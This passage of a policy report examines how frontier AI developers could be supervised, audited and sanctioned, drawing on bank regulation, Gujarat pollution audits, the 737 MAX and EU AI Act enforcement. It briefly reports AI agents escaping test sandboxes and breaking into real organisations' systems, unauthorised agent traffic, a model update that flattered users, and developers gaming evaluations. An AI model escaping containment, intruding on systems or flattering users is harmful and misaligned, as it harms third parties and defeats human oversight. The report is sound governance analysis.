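**Illustration 8.** Suppose each of six developers would, without supervision, cause a catastrophic accident once every 20 years on average. The expected number in ten years is then 6 × 10 / 20 = 3. Suppose supervision halves this to 1.5. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at most one in the decade is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which is about 20 per cent without supervision and 56 per cent with it. A decade with at most one accident would therefore be only weak evidence that supervision worked, and a decade with two wouldn't show that it had failed.

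The California researchers could detect a 9.4 per cent change because they had 818 workplaces and injuries are common. An AI regulator would have to measure things that happen more often than serious accidents. It could track how long developers take to fix the weaknesses that supervisors find, which would have exposed the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. It could also run drills in which a harmless test agent breaks a rule inside the company and supervisors time how long the monitoring staff take to notice. The developer's senior managers would be told about the drills in advance.

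The cost of supervisors would be modest by the standards of bank regulation. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, more than twice the 36 people with whom the AI Office began enforcement, according to TNW. A government that can't afford this could start with two or three people for each developer, a monthly meeting and the right to ask unexpected questions. They would miss a lot, but when the next agent escaped, somebody in government would already know whom to call and how the company's sandbox was supposed to work.

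## Relying on outside auditors and evaluators

A government with only two or three supervisors for each developer will need help, and private organisations could do much of the checking. An auditor examines whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, including its own safety plan. An evaluator tests what a model can do. Some organisations could do both. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would depend on these private organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named outside auditing as a measure that both large developers and safety advocates support.

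### Why states use private checkers

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and a developer can pay them far more than a government can. A private auditing firm can come closer to those salaries and hire within weeks. A firm that audits several developers can also compare them. Developers pay for the audits through fees, so the legislature doesn't have to fund them.

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Even if nobody offers a bribe, an auditor deciding whether a weakness is serious enough to report knows which answer the client would prefer.

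The best-known example comes from accountancy. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years. It also created a public board to inspect the audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

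Outside evaluators can also create risks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations after the Hugging Face breach. It found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside organisation's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. A law that gives evaluators access to powerful models therefore needs security rules for the evaluators too.

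### The state audit laws

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, these developers must each hire an outside auditor every year. Under the law's text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but no public body has to approve the auditor, and the developer never has to change auditors.

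The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes. This protects secrets but makes the auditor's conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

The audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks and model reports. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor would look at the developer's procedures for handling incidents but might not check whether it had reported them. Since the developer writes its own framework, a company with an undemanding one could pass easily.

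The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the state may never read the most important passages.

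An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence. The Attorney General could use it as evidence that a developer had broken its own framework. The maximum penalty for breaking a framework is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California took a different approach in two laws signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

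The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency will be able to remove the auditor from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have banned them from working there for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor could apply for a job at the developer immediately after giving it a favourable report.

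California regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois requires audits but leaves the auditors largely unregulated. Either state could improve its system considerably by adopting the other's rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a review by its board. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

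The companies agreed to deadlines for some of these commitments on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim to" meet by the end of January to review compliance.

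The government's role is unclear. In October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal task force on AI, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcements up to early October that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

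### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

An evaluator who works inside the company can notice problems during training, long before an annual audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An outsider with access to the same alerts might have asked about them sooner, but might equally have missed their importance.

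Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, and that the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product. They found neither safeguard in Anthropic's plan. As of October, they knew of no laboratory that had explained who outside the company could stop anything.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
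|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer | No independent funding in Anthropic's plan |
| What the checker may see | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Depends on the contract | Not specified in the December statement | What an employee can see |
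| Who reads the report | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The audited company | Probably the board | No legal duty to show it to the state |
| What follows a bad report | Possible penalties if a breach is proved | No automatic consequence | No legal penalty | No announced power to stop anything |
| Position in early December 2026 | Audits start in 2028 | Auditor criteria due by January 2028; register by January 2029 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Still a plan in October |

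### The Gujarat audit trial

The strongest evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a trial of private environmental audits in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state already required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution from its chimneys and in its waste water and sent the readings to the regulator.

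The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

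Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest people.

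In response, the plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

**Illustration 9.** Suppose 59 of 100 plants exceed the limit, and the auditors report only 7 of them and accuse no compliant plant. The remaining 93 plants get clean reports, 52 of which are false. The second row assumes that the new system removes 80 per cent of the false reports before any plant has reduced its pollution.

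| System | Clean reports | False clean reports | Chance that a plant with a clean report exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 93 | 52 | 56 per cent |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | about 51 | about 10 | about 20 per cent |

Without an audit, an official would estimate a 59 per cent chance that a given plant was over the limit. A clean report under the old system lowers that only to 56 per cent, so the audit is almost worthless.

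In Gujarat, technicians could prove an auditor wrong by measuring the same chimney again. Lenience is harder to expose in an AI audit, because much of the audit is a matter of judgement, such as whether a safety team has enough influence. AI auditors may still be more honest than Gujarat's were, and a wrong audit of a prominent developer would attract more attention.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

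Boeing had even more influence over the certification of its 737 MAX, because its own employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

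The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. A fault in a single sensor could set it off. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

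After sensors failed, Boeing's MCAS software forced down the noses of two aircraft, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

Employees who do the regulator's work can also come under pressure from their managers. A House committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

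Congress changed the law in December 2020 but let the FAA keep delegating. The FAA must now approve each employee who works on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without the pilot. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

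The disclosure rule is the most relevant to AI. FAA officials knew about an early version of MCAS, but their information went out of date when Boeing changed the system. Similarly, an auditor who examines an AI agent in January would need to hear about new permissions the developer gives it in March.

### A market for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private bodies a much larger role. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcomes. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI lists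 this idea among its options.

This approach has an advantage over detailed legislation because officials may find it easier to decide what harm is unacceptable than to work out how to prevent it. A private regulator could develop a new test in a month and sell it to several developers without waiting for a legislature to act.

One risk is that developers will choose the least demanding regulator. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel found a similar pattern in vehicle emissions testing in New York State (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and drivers whose cars failed were less likely to return to the same garage.

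Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check the results each private regulator achieves and withdraw the licences of those that fall short. This could work for common harms, such as successful frauds or leaks of personal data, because officials could compare how often they occur under each regulator. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, which are too rare for officials to identify a lenient regulator in time.

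The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If three private regulators shared five customers, a regulator could lose a third or more of its income when one customer left. Withdrawing one regulator's licence would also be difficult if the other two didn't have enough staff to take over its work.

California's SB 813 includes the licensing part of this idea but does not require developers to buy oversight from a licensed body. An early version would have encouraged developers to take part by giving those who were certified some protection from lawsuits. The final law offers them little besides a better reputation and some help in court.

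### Starting supervision by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract, because developers could sign one before any legislature acts. Developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ a team inside each company. A concern would go to a named manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject.

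The team could also stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

There is a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York banks settled payments with each other through an association called the clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it and published the findings, and it could suspend or expel the bank. That threat was serious because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. An AI developer that left a supervision agreement, by contrast, would still have its models, computers and customers.

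The paper acknowledges that a developer facing an order to stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. Investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could insist on supervision as a condition of doing business, but this would bind only developers that were already fairly willing to be supervised. The paper concludes that the state would need a law with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions to bind the others.

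Its other limits are more practical. The contract would have to specify what evidence justifies a stop, how long the stop lasts and how the company can appeal. The team would depend on the developer for access and often for the expertise to interpret what it saw. Large companies could afford the cost more easily than small ones. A developer that stopped work alone would fall behind its competitors, so the paper suggests that the powers to stop training and releases should take effect only once enough developers have signed. An agreement among competitors to halt work could also raise antitrust problems.

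Even so, a contract would be worth trying while Congress debates, mainly because it could test the common fund and the procedure for raising concerns. Legislatures should not treat a signed contract as a reason to delay legislation.

### When a clean report deserves weight

An official who receives a clean audit report should first find out who chose the auditor and who could replace it. Paying auditors centrally would help in AI, as it seems to have done in Gujarat. Assigning them at random would probably help less, because with only a few qualified firms, each would expect to audit the same developers again soon.

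Repeat checks would be easier with five developers than with hundreds of factories. A regulator could rerun a random tenth of the auditor's tests. The drills that would use a harmless agent to test a developer's monitoring staff could also test the auditor. An auditor who fails several of these checks should lose the right to audit.

The auditor should choose which logs to examine and which employees to interview, since a developer that chooses them can steer the result without lying. The standard should be set before the audit starts, preferably by someone other than the developer. The audit report also needs to identify the model's version and permissions.

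The full report then has to reach an authority that can act on it. Illinois could make this change fairly easily by letting a few officials read the unredacted text on the developer's premises, under the same security rules as the auditor.

Where these conditions are missing, a clean report deserves little weight. A report that a company's safeguards have failed still deserves a lot, because the auditor risks losing a paying client by saying so and has little reason to do that unless the evidence is strong.

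## Ordering corrections, restrictions and fines

An auditor's finding that a developer's safeguards have failed helps only if someone can make the developer fix them. That requires legal powers and officials willing to use them before harm occurs.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes how regulators can combine mild and severe sanctions in a pyramid. At the base, officials try persuasion, and most cases end there. If a company doesn't respond, they send a formal warning, then seek a civil penalty, then prosecute. At the top, they suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it.

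Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources, and because companies that meant to comply become defensive if officials punish them for honest mistakes. Other companies comply only when breaking the rules would leave them worse off, so persuasion works on them only if a penalty may follow. A regulator whose only sanction is closing the company has little influence over small violations, because nobody expects it to shut down a large developer over a late report. Being able to impose a moderate fine makes the regulator's warnings believable, and the fine is harder to ignore if officials can restrict the product next.

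Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating enforcement one step at a time can be a mistake when the possible damage is catastrophic. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model on Friday, a warning that gives it two weeks to comply will expire too late to prevent the release. Officials must be able to start with one of the stronger measures in such a case.

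### What supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of supervisors relying on the mildest measures for too long. Seven weeks after the bank closed, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Supervisors saw weaknesses in its management, its handling of interest rates and its liquidity (its ability to repay depositors on request).

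| Date | What supervisors did | Months before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including poor stress tests | 16 |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 |
| August 2022 | Cut the governance rating, which limited the bank's expansion | 7 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate risk | 4 |

In 2022 supervisors also began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They were still working on it when the bank failed in March 2023.

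The bank, meanwhile, made its risks look smaller. When its model showed that it had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay. When the bank failed its own liquidity tests, they chose less cautious assumptions for those too. An AI developer could do the same by replacing an evaluation that its model had failed.

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank had grown, so it moved to a different supervisory team in 2021, and the new team needed time to form its own view. Supervisors had rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 despite repeated criticism of its risk management. The Federal Reserve had also relaxed its rules for banks of that size in 2019, after Congress changed the law. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect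 more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required either.

Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single board member had conducted the review and called for an independent one. Her criticism applies mostly to the review's explanation, since no one disputes the dates. It is also unclear how much a faster agreement would have helped. By August 2022 the bonds had already lost billions of dollars in value, so tougher action on the first findings, in 2021, would probably have helped more than finishing the memorandum on time.

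### The EU's steps for general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to take similar steps for AI models since August 2026. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act sets out the measures it can request from a provider, and *Article 101* covers fines. The procedural regulation of July 2026 adds interim measures for emergencies.

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Optional, before the Commission requests a measure |
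| Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Request to reduce a risk | Same, and an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | Urgent risk of serious damage, and preliminary evidence of an infringement |
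| Fine | Intentional or negligent infringement, after the provider has had a chance to reply |

"Request" is milder than the legal effect, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The second row oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It mentions only Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. If a developer neglected security, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before requesting mitigation, rely on its broad power to restrict the model, or go straight to a fine. The power to withdraw a model therefore has fewer written conditions than the power to request mitigation, although a court would still ask whether withdrawal was proportionate.

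Providers can also settle. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk might promise, for example, to keep test agents off the internet. The Commission can then make the promise binding and end the matter. It can reopen formal proceedings it has closed if the provider breaks such a promise, if the decision to close relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

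A fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft rules had allowed 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with some redactions. It can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation.

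Providers facing a requested measure also have the procedural protections of the EU's general law on market surveillance, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the risk is urgent.

These safeguards add weeks, but building a case takes much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A developer might retire a model in that time. Fines can still deter the next violation, but officials who want to change a model's behavior quickly need an order or an agreement.

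Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a complaints channel that lets companies building on somebody else's model start the process themselves. They have to give their names, which may discourage a small company that depends on the provider it would be accusing.

National authorities handle most enforcement against high-risk AI systems. An authority that finds a dangerous system sets a deadline for correcting it, normally no more than 15 working days, and can ban or recall the system if the provider does nothing. For formal failures, such as a missing CE mark or technical file, the European Commission's *Article 83* provides for a deadline first and restriction or recall later. These powers will have little practical use for high-risk systems until the postponed rules apply. The Indian Express puts the Act's highest fine, which applies to banned practices,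 at €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any corrective order or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. It had only issued information requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary tool.

### State penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident, or break their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

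New York's amended law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million. It also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Neither California nor New York set up a procedure for taking a model off the market.

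**Illustration 10.** Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion saves €20 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. If p is the chance of a fine and F is its size, skipping the safeguard pays when p × F is less than €20 million. The largest possible EU fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million, so a 1 in 30 chance of that fine is enough to cancel the saving. The table treats a dollar as equal to a euro.

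| Law | Maximum fine | What would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | A 3.3 per cent chance of the maximum fine |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 20 maximum fines |
| New York, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 maximum fines |
| New York, as passed in 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 2 maximum fines |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the EU figure is too optimistic. The state figures leave out lawsuits and lost customers, and they depend on whether a court counts a month-long failure as one violation or thirty. Even so, a state fine of this size matters to a large developer mainly because of the bad publicity.

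### Emergency suspension

Federal bills such as FRONTIER and SAFE AI would add the power to stop a model quickly. Under the July version of FRONTIER, danger alone could trigger a suspension. The EU's interim measures also require preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act, so a developer that followed every rule but still produced a dangerous model could contest them.

Tech Policy Press describes another American proposal, under which developers would build a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down their own models. An effective shutdown requires both the legal power to order it and the technical means to carry it out. An official can sign an order in an hour, but the developer may need days to find every running copy, including agents on customers' computers. A regulator could make developers practise a shutdown and report how long it took.

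Officials can also hesitate to use an emergency power they have. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European authorities the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months.

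An agency that can suspend a product on suspicion could abuse that power, for the same reasons that supervisors could abuse their discretion. A short time limit would help. For example, an initial suspension could expire after 14 days unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it.

### What it means to recall a model

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and Article 93 uses the same words for models. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting the product back from customers or disabling it.

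A developer can easily disable a model that it runs on its own computers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and three days later it began to restore the previous version. A rollback requires the developer to keep the old version ready, and it achieves little if the old version has the same defect.

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published. Officials can ask websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and they can warn people who use it. Those steps reduce careless use but don't affect someone who has a copy and intends harm, so a recall is then little more than a public warning.

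Withdrawing a hosted model also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. The order produced changes much faster than a fine would have, with modest disruption to programmers. But few organisations relied on these models then, and a hospital whose software now runs on one could not replace it in two days.

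Officials can limit such damage with a narrower order. If agents are attacking websites, the developer could switch off their internet access and leave the chatbot running. It could also refuse new customers while existing ones move to another model, with extra time for essential services. Moving customers would be easier if their contracts already specified a fallback version.

Internal use is a bigger gap in the EU's powers. The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the market, so a developer could withdraw a model from the public and keep using it to write code for its successor. A request for mitigation might cover that use, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, and the developer could invoke the exemption for research and testing. Even on the Commission's broad reading, which Punto Informatico reported, that exemption ends only after a model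 has escaped. A better law would let officials suspend particular permissions inside the company, such as an agent's right to change working code or start a training run. Officials would need access to the developer's logs to check that it had complied.

### The dispute over early enforcement

Before the EU's powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident had drawn attention to them. The November open letter that Uuk summarises took the same position.

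The Commission prefers what one official called a "constructive dialogue", and Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, that is a small move up the pyramid.

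Companies' main argument for caution is that they should know what the rules mean before anyone punishes them. This argument has some force in the summer's cases because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. A developer that adopted a reasonable reading of an unclear exemption may not have been negligent, and the Commission can impose fines only for negligent or intentional violations. If the Commission lost its first big case in court, its later warnings would carry less weight.

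Waiting doesn't make the law clearer, however, because the Court of Justice can rule only after the Commission makes a decision that a company can challenge. The Commission could start with a case where the duty is plain, such as a provider that still refuses to publish its training summary. In harder cases it could seek binding commitments, which would protect people sooner than a ruling on the exemption. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with the EU's data protection law. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

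American politics makes any decision riskier for the Commission, because most of the leading developers are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has still acted against American AI companies under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, as Help Net Security reports. But outsiders can't tell whether an autumn without public action reflects careful preparation or fear of retaliation. The Commission could reduce some of that suspicion by publishing the deadlines it has set and saying what happens when a company misses them.

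### When to move up a step

Regulators find it easier to escalate if they have decided beforehand what would make them do so. Silicon Valley Bank and the 737 MAX suggest these criteria:

- The developer misses a deadline for a repair without a good reason.
- A weakness that officials have already reported turns up again, in the same model or its successor.
- The developer conceals information or gives false answers. This should lead directly to a penalty, because the lower steps depend on honest answers.
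- The possible damage grows while the weakness remains, for example because the model gains users or permissions. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled in two years.
- The next failure could be catastrophic or impossible to reverse. Officials should then restrict the model first and negotiate afterwards.

A case that meets one of these criteria should escalate automatically unless a named senior official records why it shouldn't. Staff would no longer need to build consensus before acting, and anyone who wanted to wait would have to justify the delay.

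Automatic rules can fail if they depend on the wrong measurement. American law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank looked well capitalised until the run because accounting rules let it leave about $15 billion of bond losses out of the calculation. A rule that relied only on a model's test scores would have the same weakness, since developers can train for the tests. They would find it harder to disguise a missed deadline or a false statement.

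Regulators should also specify in each order what would end it. If they restrict an agent because it escaped from a sandbox, they could agree to lift the restriction once the developer has rebuilt the sandbox and an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to break out. Without such a test, an agency could keep the restriction for years out of caution or lift it under pressure from a minister.

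## Revising the rules as evidence comes in

A rule that covers every developer stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the facts behind it have changed, whereas an order against one developer can end when that developer fixes the problem. IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) calls the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with science and technology the "pacing problem".

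### Planned adaptation and its record

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term planned adaptation for a policy in which the government commits in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and systematically gathers new evidence for that review. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University work on the closely related idea of adaptive regulation. Under both approaches, officials write a rule, collect data on how it works, review it and revise it if the evidence supports a change.

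Governments have promised to revise rules as evidence comes in far more often than they have done it. Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, describe progress as slow.

McCray and colleagues looked for examples of planned adaptation in US federal regulation, mostly of health, safety and the environment. They found 32 initiatives that appeared to involve regular revision, but only five met their definition. Six of the others were announcements of reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the reviews had ever taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence on the rules' effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any rule that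 had changed as a result.

The five programmes that qualified covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The air pollution programme was the most developed. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Its scientists summarise the health evidence, a committee of outside experts checks the summary, and other officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit.

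The reviews changed how the agency regulated soot and dust. It first measured all airborne particles together. After studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had given the agency more research money than it asked for, which paid for studies designed to be ready for the next review. The programme also loosened some limits. But the EPA regularly missed the five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several only after someone sued.

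Accidents, rather than a fixed schedule, prompt reviews of aircraft safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each crash and recommends changes, but the FAA decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations.

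All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. This makes it harder for an agency to ignore evidence that its own rule was a mistake. The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office could play the same role if the Commission had to respond publicly to its findings.

A plan also needs continuing funding. The nutrition reviews took place about every five years until their regular funding ended. After that, they happened only when there were enough sponsors.

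Bennear and Wiener later looked at how US agencies carry out periodic reviews. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), they report finding at least 40 statutes that require such reviews. About half set an interval, such as every five years, and the rest only ask for reviews "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when a statute required them and set a clear interval. The best programmes collected data continuously instead of rushing to write a report before the deadline.

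Researchers have found that legislators rarely explain why they chose a particular review interval. In principle, reviews should be more frequent when the subject changes quickly and less frequent when each review is expensive. By that standard, an AI rule needs more frequent reviews than an air pollution limit.

### Six ways to revise a rule

Legislators can choose among several methods of revision, and the AI Act already includes most of them.

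| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Accountability | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review | Slow, and often late | High between reviews | High if the findings are public | Greatest around each review |
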